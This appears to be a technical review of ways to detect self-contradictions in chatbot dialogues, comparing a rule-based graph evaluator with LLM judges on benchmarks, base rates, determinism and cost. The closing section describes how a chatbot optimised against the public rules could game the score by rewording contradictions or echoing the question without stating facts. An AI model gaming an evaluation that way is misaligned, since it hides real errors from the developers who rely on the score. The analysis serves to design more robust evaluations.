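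It is also unclear how closely the conversations match the original benchmark. Shil and Samui report results for MultiChallenge sessions of more than 30 turns, but the benchmark's conversations have at most ten, or about 20 if every message is counted separately. They also had each model regenerate all the assistant's replies, so the final user message may no longer test for a contradiction. If the new replies never mention registering the e-reader, a model can agree, without contradicting itself, that the only step left is choosing a book.

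In another comparison, Shil and Samui ranked six models by the quality of their conversations:

| Model | Human rank | SKG-Eval score | LLM judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTOSS-20B | 1 | 0.766 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2 | 0.756 | 0.954 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 0.742 | 0.971 |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 | 0.741 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 0.734 | 0.962 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 0.709 | 0.951 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Six models make 15 pairs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model higher, and discordant if they disagree:

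τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

SKG-Eval's ranking is identical to the human one, so its tau is 1. For the judge, the printed scores give 10 concordant and 5 discordant pairs, so tau is (10 − 5) / 15 = 0.33. The paper prints 0.73, which would require 13 concordant pairs. Correcting this error increases SKG-Eval's lead over the judge.

Six models are too few to say much about the judge, since about 23% of random rankings would have a tau of at least 0.33. SKG-Eval's perfect ranking is much less likely to be luck, since only 1 in 720 random rankings would be perfect, although two of its scores differ by only 0.001.

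The ranking is still weak evidence about contradictions. Several models had almost perfect logic scores, and Shil and Samui attribute these models' lower overall scores to relevance and weak connections with earlier turns. The judge's scores average 0.97 against SKG-Eval's 0.74, but this doesn't prove that the judge missed contradictions, because the models may rarely have contradicted themselves.

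### Newer judges on real model errors

*VISTA* tests judges more directly. Its 500 dialogues, half of which end in a contradiction, come from Sato and colleagues' collection of replies written by language models. The table shows how well five models did as direct judges. The last column shows their F1 in a version of VISTA's method, which gives the model a list of claims from earlier turns along with the dialogue.

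| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 as direct judge | F1 with claims and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.6% | 86.8% | 89.1 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 63.6% | 74.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.0% | 74.8% | 71.2 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 94.4% | 67.0 | 42.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 86.7% | 52.0% | 65.0 | 72.7 |

GPT-5's F1 of 89.1 is higher than SKG-Eval's 79.8 on SKG-PROBE, but the dialogues differ, so the two scores don't show which method is better. GPT-4o missed 36% of the contradictions in this test, which supports Shil and Samui's complaint about poor recall. GPT-5 missed 13%, so GPT-4o is a poor proxy for LLM judges in general.

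The percentages imply that Llama flagged about 219 of the 250 consistent dialogues, compared with about 20 for GPT-5.

VISTA's standard method splits a reply into claims and checks them against earlier claims without showing the model the dialogue. With this method, GPT-5's recall was only 15.2%. In one conversation, the assistant says that its brother lives out of town and later that he lives in the city. The dialogue makes clear that both claims are about the same brother, but without it they could be about two. When GPT-5 could also read the dialogue, its recall rose to 86.4%.

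The list of earlier claims was still useful to weaker models. Removing the list but keeping the dialogue lowered DeepSeek's F1 from 72.7 to 50.0 and GPT-4o's from 82.0 to 76.2, but GPT-5's by only one point. A program that extracts facts can therefore help a judge even if the program doesn't make the decision.

### Contradictions without a clear marker

Some self-contradictions contain no "not", no pair of opposites and no changed number. In May 2026, Tang and colleagues planted such cases by instructing the model that wrote their test conversations to avoid obvious reversals and shift a qualifier instead, for example from "primary factor" to "one of several factors". A ferry assistant might say that wind is the main cause of delays and later that it is one of several causes. SKG-Eval's rules for negation, opposites and numbers wouldn't apply to this change. The two claims, like some others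 with shifted qualifiers, are arguably compatible.

To get credit, a judge had to pick the better of two conversations, find the faulty turn and name the type of fault. The 21 judges split, with some right and others wrong, on 94 of the 96 self-contradiction pairs that passed the automatic quality checks. By comparison, they were unanimous on 52 of 156 pairs in which the assistant had made up an answer.

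The strict scoring understates how well the judges find contradictions, because a judge that finds the right turn but gives it the wrong label gets no credit. The weakest judges often labelled self-contradictions as evasion. The result shows that subtle contradictions separate strong judges from weak ones, but it doesn't show what share of contradictions a typical judge would catch.

Tang and colleagues also tried four rewritten prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, which had done worse than expected. The prompts added hints about the fault types, explicit comparisons, decision rules or step-by-step reasoning. None raised Opus 4.7's accuracy to that of the older Opus 4.6 with the ordinary prompt. These prompts improved the judge's general instructions, whereas the questions behind MultiChallenge's jump from 31% to 94% specified what to check in one particular reply.

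### Harmless statements that look contradictory

A detector also has to avoid flagging harmless statements, and easy test cases don't show whether it can. *TWIST* (Panda, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with 161 draft messages. Each draft had to be checked for contradictions with anything its recipient had said in a conversation of 369 to 689 turns. Like detecting self-contradiction, this requires finding an earlier statement and comparing it with a new one, although here the earlier statement is another person's.

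Of the drafts, 38 contradicted the record and 61 were plainly consistent. The other 62 looked contradictory but were harmless, for example because they acknowledged a change of mind. The table shows how three models did with the full transcript and with only the relevant messages.

| Model | What it read | Contradictions caught | Harmless look-alikes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Full transcript | 95% | 37% |
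| Claude | Full transcript | 95% | 92% |
| Gemini | Full transcript | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Relevant messages only | 100% | 42% |
| Claude | Relevant messages only | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini | Relevant messages only | 100% | 87% |

The models had similar recall, but with the full transcript, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 63% of the look-alikes and Claude only 8%. In the VISTA test, GPT-4o wrongly flagged only about 7% of consistent dialogues, so a false-alarm rate from one test may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

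Showing the models only the relevant messages helped them catch every contradiction, but it also led Claude to flag half of the cases that only looked contradictory. Two statements can seem incompatible without the part of the conversation that reconciles them.

Panda works for MindTwin, a company that sells a memory system, and included that system in the test. The system wrongly flagged just 2% of the look-alikes, but it caught only 42% of the contradictions.

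### When contradictions are rare

Precision on a balanced test can be far higher than precision in normal use, as the results for DECODE showed. If π is the share of replies that contain a contradiction and the false-alarm rate is the share of consistent replies that a detector flags, then:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

A detector with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 3% has a precision of 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.03), or about 96%, on a balanced test. If only 2% of replies contain a contradiction, then among 1,000 replies the detector catches 16 of the 20 contradictions and wrongly flags about 29 of the 980 consistent replies. Its precision is then 16/45, or about 35%.

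The next table applies the same calculation to the judges in VISTA, with false-alarm rates that follow from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision if 50% are contradictions | Precision if 2% are contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 80% | 3% | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 8% | 92% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 7% | 90% | 15% |
| GPT-4o with claims and dialogue | 83% | 19% | 81% | 8% |
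| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 88% | 52% | 2% |

Changing the share of contradictions can reverse which of two methods has the higher F1. On VISTA's balanced test, adding claims to GPT-4o raised F1 from 74.5 to 82.0. If only 2% of replies contained a contradiction, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give an F1 of about 15 with the claims and 25 without them, because the extra false alarms would outweigh the extra detections.

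These judges would probably have higher precision in ordinary chat than in the last column, because the consistent replies in Sato and colleagues' collection are unusually hard to classify.

A detector with low precision can still estimate how common contradictions are. Zhang and colleagues use a standard correction from medical screening, which for this purpose is:

estimated share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

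The example detector flags 4.54% of replies, so the estimate is (0.0454 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 2%, which is correct. But the formula is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate were 4% and the developer assumed 3%, the estimate would be 3.3%. The correction also fails when a detector flags nothing, as in the release check for the ordering assistant, because there are no flags to correct.

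### Thousands of comparisons in one conversation

A detector that compares individual facts has many more chances to make a mistake than a judge that gives one verdict per reply. Suppose a conversation has 20 turns with five facts each. The 100 facts make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Each turn contains 10 of these pairs, or 200 across all turns, which leaves 4,750 pairs of facts from different turns.

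If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of consistent pairs, it raises an average of 4.75 false alarms in a consistent 20-turn conversation. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms is less than 1%. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of replies raises an average of 0.6 false alarms in the same conversation.

An error rate of 0.1% per pair therefore isn't better than one of 3% per reply. Comparing the five facts in the last turn with all earlier facts gives 475 pairs. To keep the false-alarm rate for that reply at 3%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one pair in 16,000.

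SKG-Eval makes fewer comparisons because it compares only facts that share a node. If the 100 facts concern 20 things, with five facts about each from five different turns, only 200 pairs remain. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per pair would then produce 0.2 false alarms. In practice the rate would be higher, because the remaining pairs are the most likely to look contradictory, such as the ferry carrying cars and the ferry carrying bicycles.

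### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would have rules and LLM judges read the same conversations, decide whether the latest reply contradicts something the assistant said earlier, and identify the earlier turn. Both should follow the same policy on whether a reply that openly corrects an earlier statement counts as a contradiction. The developer should set all thresholds on separate conversations, then report precision, recall and the false-alarm rate per reply.

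The harmless cases should include statements that look contradictory but aren't. For a ferry assistant, these could be a longer crossing time given for a slower night boat, a corrected crossing time, or a statement that August travel "increases" the fare followed by a statement that it "does not decrease" the fare. The contradictions should include paraphrases and kinds of conflict that no rule covers. Some conversations should come from ordinary use, with contradictions as rare as they normally are.

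Developers who write test cases around their own rules give those rules an advantage, and a model can get a similar advantage from cases it wrote itself. In the test by Tang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and ranked second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other judges hardly changed.

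Model-written cases need human review before use. Human review removed 36 of Panda's 74 supposedly contradictory drafts, mostly because the cited messages didn't establish the contradiction on their own. When Panda ran the judges without conversation history, GPT-4o still flagged 71% of the contradictory drafts, so their wording alone must have revealed many of them. Testing each detector without the earlier turns is a simple way to find such clues.

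Human labels also need checking. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently review 80 conversations with the ordering assistant. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, but both flagged only 8 of the same ones. With a single reviewer, a detector could lose precision for flagging a real defect that the reviewer missed. Rechecking every case that a detector or reviewer flags would correct some of these mistakes, and checking a random sample of the remaining cases would give an estimate of how many contradictions they all missed.

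Testing recall on natural conversations requires checking many replies. If 2% of replies contain a contradiction, finding 100 contradictions takes about 5,000 replies. Even then, a measured recall of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%, so the test could miss a modest difference between two methods.

### Using rules to screen cases for a judge

A developer can use rules to pick out suspicious replies and pass only those to a judge, which confirms or rejects each conflict. The table shows what this could achieve if 2% of replies contain a contradiction and the rules' errors are independent of the judge's. The figures for the rules come from the example detector, and those for the judge come from GPT-5's results in VISTA.

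| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 80% | 3% | 35% |
| Judge alone | 87% | 8% | 18% |
| Flag only if both agree | 69% | 0.24% | 86% |
| Flag if either finds a conflict | 97% | 11% | 16% |

Requiring both methods to agree greatly improves precision because a consistent reply is wrongly flagged only if both make an error. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the same cases can cause errors in both. For example, the rules and the judge could both mix up two sailings with similar names. Mantravadi and colleagues raised precision on legal documents by combining a classifier with GPT-4o, although neither model screened cases for the other.

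The judge can remove the rules' false alarms but can't recover contradictions they miss, so screening rules should be more lenient than rules that make the final decision. If looser rules have a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, overall recall with the same judge rises from 69% to 82%, while precision falls from 86% to 51%. The judge also has to read about 215 of every 1,000 replies instead of 45.

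Using rules to flag possible contradictions and an LLM judge to review them suits conflicts that rules can detect but not interpret. For example, a program can easily find that an assistant gave both 40 and 55 minutes for a crossing, and the judge can then decide whether the second answer was about another boat. The judge isn't needed if a booking assistant stores a single crossing time in a fixed slot and the conversation contains no correction.

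Rules often miss contradictions that depend on general knowledge, such as a model saying it is vegetarian and later saying it loved the steak, or on a subtle change of emphasis. The LLM judge should check every reply if catching these contradictions is important. If it is less important, the judge can check a random sample of the replies that the rules did not flag, which also gives an estimate of how many contradictions the rules miss.

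The judge should receive the two conflicting statements, the conversation around them and a narrow question. For the ferry, the question could be: "In turn 2 the assistant gave the crossing time as 40 minutes. Does turn 9 give a different time for the same crossing without explaining the change?" A program could fill in such a question from the two stored facts and their turn numbers. Without the surrounding conversation, the judge could miss contradictions, as GPT-5 did in VISTA, or flag harmless statements, as Claude did in TWIST.

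Zhang and colleagues propose a similar design for the ordering assistant, in which the judge sees how the cart, the open order and the customer's stated allergies changed between turns. They haven't tested it, but they suggest an experiment comparing it with adding the missing categories to the judge's scoring. They expect that the new categories will improve the labels on faults the judge already notices, and that the record of changes will help it find faults that span several turns.

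## Determinism, cost and the record of each decision

A deterministic detector always gives the same verdict on the same conversation. This is useful for testing, because a changed score then means that the chatbot changed, not the detector. A deterministic detector can still be wrong, and its verdict can still change when a statement is reworded without changing its meaning.

SKG-Eval's checks can give the same wrong result on every run. After "Dogs are allowed on board", the negation check always flags "Dogs are not allowed on board" but always misses "Dogs are banned on board", because "banned" isn't on its list. SKG-Eval also raises a false alarm every time a dialogue says that August travel "increases" the fare and later that it "does not decrease" it.

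LLM judges show the same split. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested how consistently models pick the better of two answers. On one benchmark, repeated verdicts from the small model Qwen 3 8B agreed at 0.992, where 1 is perfect, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.977. But swapping the order of the two answers changed Qwen's verdict on 18.9% of items and Gemini's on 3.5%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) reworded a judge's prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested.

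### Which steps can vary

SKG-Eval calls a language model in only one of its steps:

| Step | Same result on every run? |
|---|---|
| Extract triples with a language model | Not guaranteed |
| Turn names and relations into embeddings | Yes, on the same software and hardware |
| Merge subjects that refer to the same thing | Yes, given the same triples and embeddings |
| Remove facts the user asked to change | Yes, if the procedure is fixed |
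| Run the nine checks and calculate the score | Yes |

A frozen embedding model can still give slightly different numbers on another processor. The difference matters only when a similarity falls almost exactly on a threshold, such as the 0.80 used for merging subjects.

Shil and Samui call the whole system "quasi-deterministic". Their proof that the logic score is repeatable assumes that the extractor's output is already fixed. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that builds a graph from technical documents, with the same division between extraction and later steps. Two extractions of the same text gave different numbers of entities even with the model's temperature fixed. Every later step was reproducible when given the same extracted data.

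### Why temperature 0 is not enough

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a score. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is, and at 0 the model always takes the token with the highest score. The output would then be the same every time if the scores didn't change between runs.

The scores change because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

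Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of additions varies in practice. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chips divide up the additions. The same batch gives the same result, but a user can't control how many other people are using the service. Fixing the random seed doesn't help because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, the seed controls only the random choice of tokens, not the arithmetic.

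Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

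A rounding difference changes the chosen token only when the top two scores nearly tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it processed texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and all 62 were among the 4.3% of steps with the smallest gap between the top two scores. Such changes are rare per token but add up over a whole answer. In a test on mathematics questions with a less precise number format, about 0.65% of steps changed, and 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere.

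A quick test can miss the effect of batching on a model's scores. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, batching changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of steps when texts were 384 tokens long and the batch size was 8 or 16. At 512 tokens, it changed none. A developer who tested only the longer texts would conclude that the model was repeatable.

Mixture-of-experts models can add another source of variation. They send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice can depend on what else is in the batch. SKG-Eval's extractor, Nemotron 3 Nano, is a mixture-of-experts model.

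Temperature 0 isn't always available. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) compared repeated runs on 14 commercial deployments. Eight rejected the setting, and four from Google accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did run at temperature 0, but some of its assessments still changed between runs.

### How one triple changes the verdict

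Suppose the assistant has said that the crossing takes 40 minutes, then writes in turn 9, "The trip across takes 55 minutes". The extractor might name the subject of the later statement "crossing" on one run and "trip" on another. A similarity of 0.65 between the two names would be too low for SKG-Eval to merge them.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Subject in turn 9 | crossing | trip |
| Compared with the 40 minutes? | Yes | No |
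| Logic score | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Quality of the turn, with a relevance of 0.80 | 0.40 | At least 0.83 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

In run B, the new facts are only loosely related to the earlier conversation, which lowers the consistency score to 0.65. The turn still passes easily because the program never detects the contradiction.

A changed label can also create a false contradiction. "Dogs are not allowed on the upper deck" adds a detail to "Dogs are allowed on board". If the extractor labels the new fact an elaboration, the program drops the pair. If it labels the fact a denial, and "on board" and "on the upper deck" have a similarity above 0.40, the negation check flags a conflict with a confidence of 0.95. The rules are the same in both runs, so the correct reply fails only because one word of the extractor's output changed.

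Shil and Samui don't report how often their extractor's output changes between runs, but *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) measured this for another extractor. It extracted legal issues from 50 court judgments twice, at temperature 0 and with the same seed. Scoring one run against the other gave an F1 of 78.3%, about the same as the model's agreement with a human expert. Legal issues are less clearly defined than crossing times, so the extracted output for a ferry conversation should vary less.

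*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated claim extraction three times on the same text. The average overlap between runs (shared claims divided by distinct claims across both runs) was 0.89 for one text and 0.79 for another. At 0.79, two runs with 25 claims each would share about 22. Some of the remaining claims may differ only in wording, but wording can affect whether SKG-Eval merges two subjects.

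In *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025), the quality scores of repeated extractions from one paper differed by an average of only 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.043 for Claude Opus 4.6. But two sets of triples can be equally good and still differ, and a contradiction may depend on a triple that only one of them contains.

### Making extraction repeatable

The simplest remedy is to extract the triples from each turn once and save them. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) similarly recommends archiving a model's raw output, since neither temperature 0 nor a seed guarantees the same result. Anyone with the saved triples can recalculate every score exactly. Saving them doesn't lower recall, but if the extractor missed the 40 minutes in turn 2, every later run will miss the conflict too. Combining the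 triples from several extractions before saving them should raise recall but would also add more mistakes.

Saved triples can't be reused when a developer tests a new version of a chatbot, because its replies will differ from the old ones and need a fresh extraction. Part of any change in the score may therefore still come from the extractor.

A model run on the developer's own computer gives the same output for the same input if the model, software and hardware stay the same and the software adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of its fixed-order software. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that a more precise number format also removed every change in their small model's output, but used about twice the memory and computation.

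Recall needn't fall if the developer runs the same model locally, which is possible with Nemotron because its weights are public. Limited hardware may require a smaller model. *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025), for example, considered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters so that others could repeat the work on modest graphics cards. A smaller model may miss more facts, and contradictions involving a fact it consistently misses will never be detected.

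A rule-based extractor avoids the problem entirely but probably loses the most recall. It would treat "You'll be across in 55 minutes" the same way every time, but would never match it to the crossing. It is a reasonable choice for a booking assistant with a few standard replies, but a poor one for open conversation.

Splitting the text before extraction can reduce variation between runs but not remove it. In *ATOM* (2025), repeated extractions with GPT-4.1 overlapped much more when the input was a list of short, single facts than a whole paragraph. The splitting can also vary if a language model does it.

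### The cost of 1,000 turns

Shil and Samui measured the time and cost of scoring 1,000 turns. ECoh, the last system in the table, is a small model trained to rate whether a reply fits the message before it.

| Evaluator | Seconds per turn | Total cost | Reported repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKG-Eval | 0.31 | $0.71 | Deterministic |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 1.40 | $27.10 | Standard deviation of 0.04 |
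| GPT-4o, latest exchange only | 0.90 | $12.40 | Standard deviation of 0.03 |
| ECoh | 0.18 | Not given | Exact |

SKG-Eval cost about one thirty-eighth as much as the GPT-4o judge that was given the whole conversation, and it was 4.5 times as fast. Part of the saving comes from its rules, which cost almost nothing to run, and from reading each turn only once, whereas the judge rereads the conversation at every turn. But SKG-Eval also uses a much smaller language model, so a judge built on that model would be cheaper too.

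SKG-Eval's low cost makes it attractive for screening. If it passes 45 of every 1,000 replies to the judge, as in the earlier example of combining the two, the total cost is about $0.71 + 45 × $0.0271 = $1.93, assuming the flagged replies cost the average amount to judge.

"Deterministic" in this table means that SKG-Eval gives the same scores for the same extracted triples, but the judge's standard deviation includes variation from its language model. A fair comparison would require Shil and Samui to repeat the extraction too and report how much SKG-Eval's scores changed. They also don't state how many times they ran the judge, or whether the 0.04 applies to single replies or to an average. If it is an average, many verdicts could have changed between runs while the average barely moved.

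A method can be repeatable but inaccurate. ECoh gives exactly the same scores each time and is the fastest of the four, but its mean F1 on Shil and Samui's planted conflicts was 38.2, compared with 60.4 for the GPT-4o judge given the whole conversation.

### How often judges change their verdicts

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. Repeating the test unchanged altered the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. Nearly as many outcomes changed in one direction as in the other, so the overall score moved by only about one point, and a developer who looked only at that score would think the judge was very steady.

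The verdicts that changed were mostly close calls. The verdict changed for 43.4% of prompts that had been exact ties in a separate run, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner. Asking for the verdict without any reasoning reduced the changes to between 2.0% and 7.0%, but the judge then declared many more ties, so the more repeatable verdicts weren't necessarily more informative.

Other judges vary much less. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0. On one benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on only 0.13% of comparisons, compared with 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the comparisons where Gemini changed its verdict at least once, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

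None of these experiments tested contradiction detection, and choosing the better of two good answers is often a matter of taste. Questions with a few fixed answers are closer to contradiction detection. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents had admitted, omitted or misreported that their work was incomplete. The model judged each of 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of them. A single verdict matched the majority verdict 97.7% of the time.

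*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had models decide whether an answer met a given criterion. One LLM judge gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 items when asked twice. Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of a written answer, changed its verdict on about 3% of items over five runs, always on items with an average probability close to 0.5. An NLI classifier offered as an online service could vary in the same way, even though its weights are fixed.

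A developer can reduce the variation by asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's test, which used a higher temperature and deliberately close comparisons, a majority of 11 verdicts was enough to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability on average. At the prices Shil and Samui report, 11 verdicts on each of 1,000 turns would cost about $298. A strong judge with a narrow question would probably need far fewer verdicts. A majority vote doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes consistently.

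### A certificate for the crossing time

When SKG-Eval flags a conflict, it produces a contradiction certificate with five parts: the node that the two facts share, the new fact, the earlier fact, the check that fired and its confidence. For the ferry's crossing time, it would contain:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Shared node | crossing |
| New fact | (crossing, takes, 55 minutes), turn 9 |
| Earlier fact | (crossing, takes, 40 minutes), turn 2 |
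| Check | Numeric mismatch |
| Confidence | 0.92 |

An auditor can open turns 2 and 9 and confirm that the assistant, not the user, made both statements. The auditor can also check whether the extractor dropped a condition such as "in winter" and whether the assistant corrected itself between the two turns. The auditor can then apply the rule by hand and see that the check correctly flagged a contradiction, because the relations are the same and the numbers differ.

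Shil and Samui assigned a fixed confidence of 0.92 to every numeric mismatch, so the value doesn't mean that 92% of such flags are correct. To find the real precision, a developer would have to check a sample of certificates from that rule.

A certificate also doesn't identify which statement is wrong. In one of Shil and Samui's examples, an assistant says that compound interest grows linearly and later that it grows exponentially. The method flags the later turn, even though its statement is correct.

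The five parts leave out some information an auditor would want. The original sentences would make extraction errors easier to spot, and the versions of the extractor, embedding model and word lists would let someone else reproduce the result. An auditor also can't use the certificates to look for missed conflicts, because the program issues them only for conflicts it finds. To make that possible, the program would need to save all the triples and list the pairs it compared and dropped.

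An LLM judge can also name two turns and explain why they conflict, and an auditor can check those turns. But the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect what led the model to its verdict. With a rule, the auditor can confirm what caused the flag by changing "55" to "40" in the saved triple and seeing the flag disappear.

### Optimising against public rules

Fixed, public rules are easy to exploit. Developers can learn from SKG-Eval's published thresholds and markers which contradictions it can't detect, and a chatbot trained to raise its score could learn to hide its contradictions instead of making fewer. For example, it could write "banned" instead of "not allowed", or "just under an hour" instead of "55 minutes".

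It could also avoid stating facts. Suppose a user asks "How long does the crossing take?" and the assistant replies "You asked how long the crossing takes." If the extractor finds no facts in this reply, the program gives it full marks for consistency and logic. Relevance depends on how similar the reply is to the question, and these two are almost the same. With a relevance of 0.90, the reply would score about 0.95. A reference answer wouldn't help, because SKG-Eval ignores reference answers when the question has fewer than ten words.

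The main reply to this objection is that secrecy offers little protection. Nie and colleagues used a classifier that had no published rules to exploit, but choosing replies by its score removed nearly all of the flags and only about a fifth of the contradictions that people saw. LLM judges have similar weaknesses. Ayyagari cites research in which superficial features of a text changed the verdicts of LLM safety evaluators, even though its substance stayed the same. Random variation in a judge's verdicts doesn't prevent exploitation either, since training can still optimize for the average verdict.

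When the rules are public, outsiders can find a loophole and show exactly how it works. The developer can then add "banned" to the list, run the new version on saved triples and see every verdict that changes. But each correction covers only the loopholes someone has noticed, and a chatbot in training can try far more wordings than a person can list.

This matters little to a developer who only wants to find mistakes in finished conversations, because nothing rewards the chatbot for exploiting gaps in the rules. But if the score decides which model to release or serves as a training reward, the developer needs a separate test that the chatbot has never been trained against. For example, people could check a random sample of unflagged replies for contradictions and for answers that avoid the question. If the SKG-Eval score rises while the sample shows no improvement, the chatbot is probably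 learning to avoid triggering the rules.
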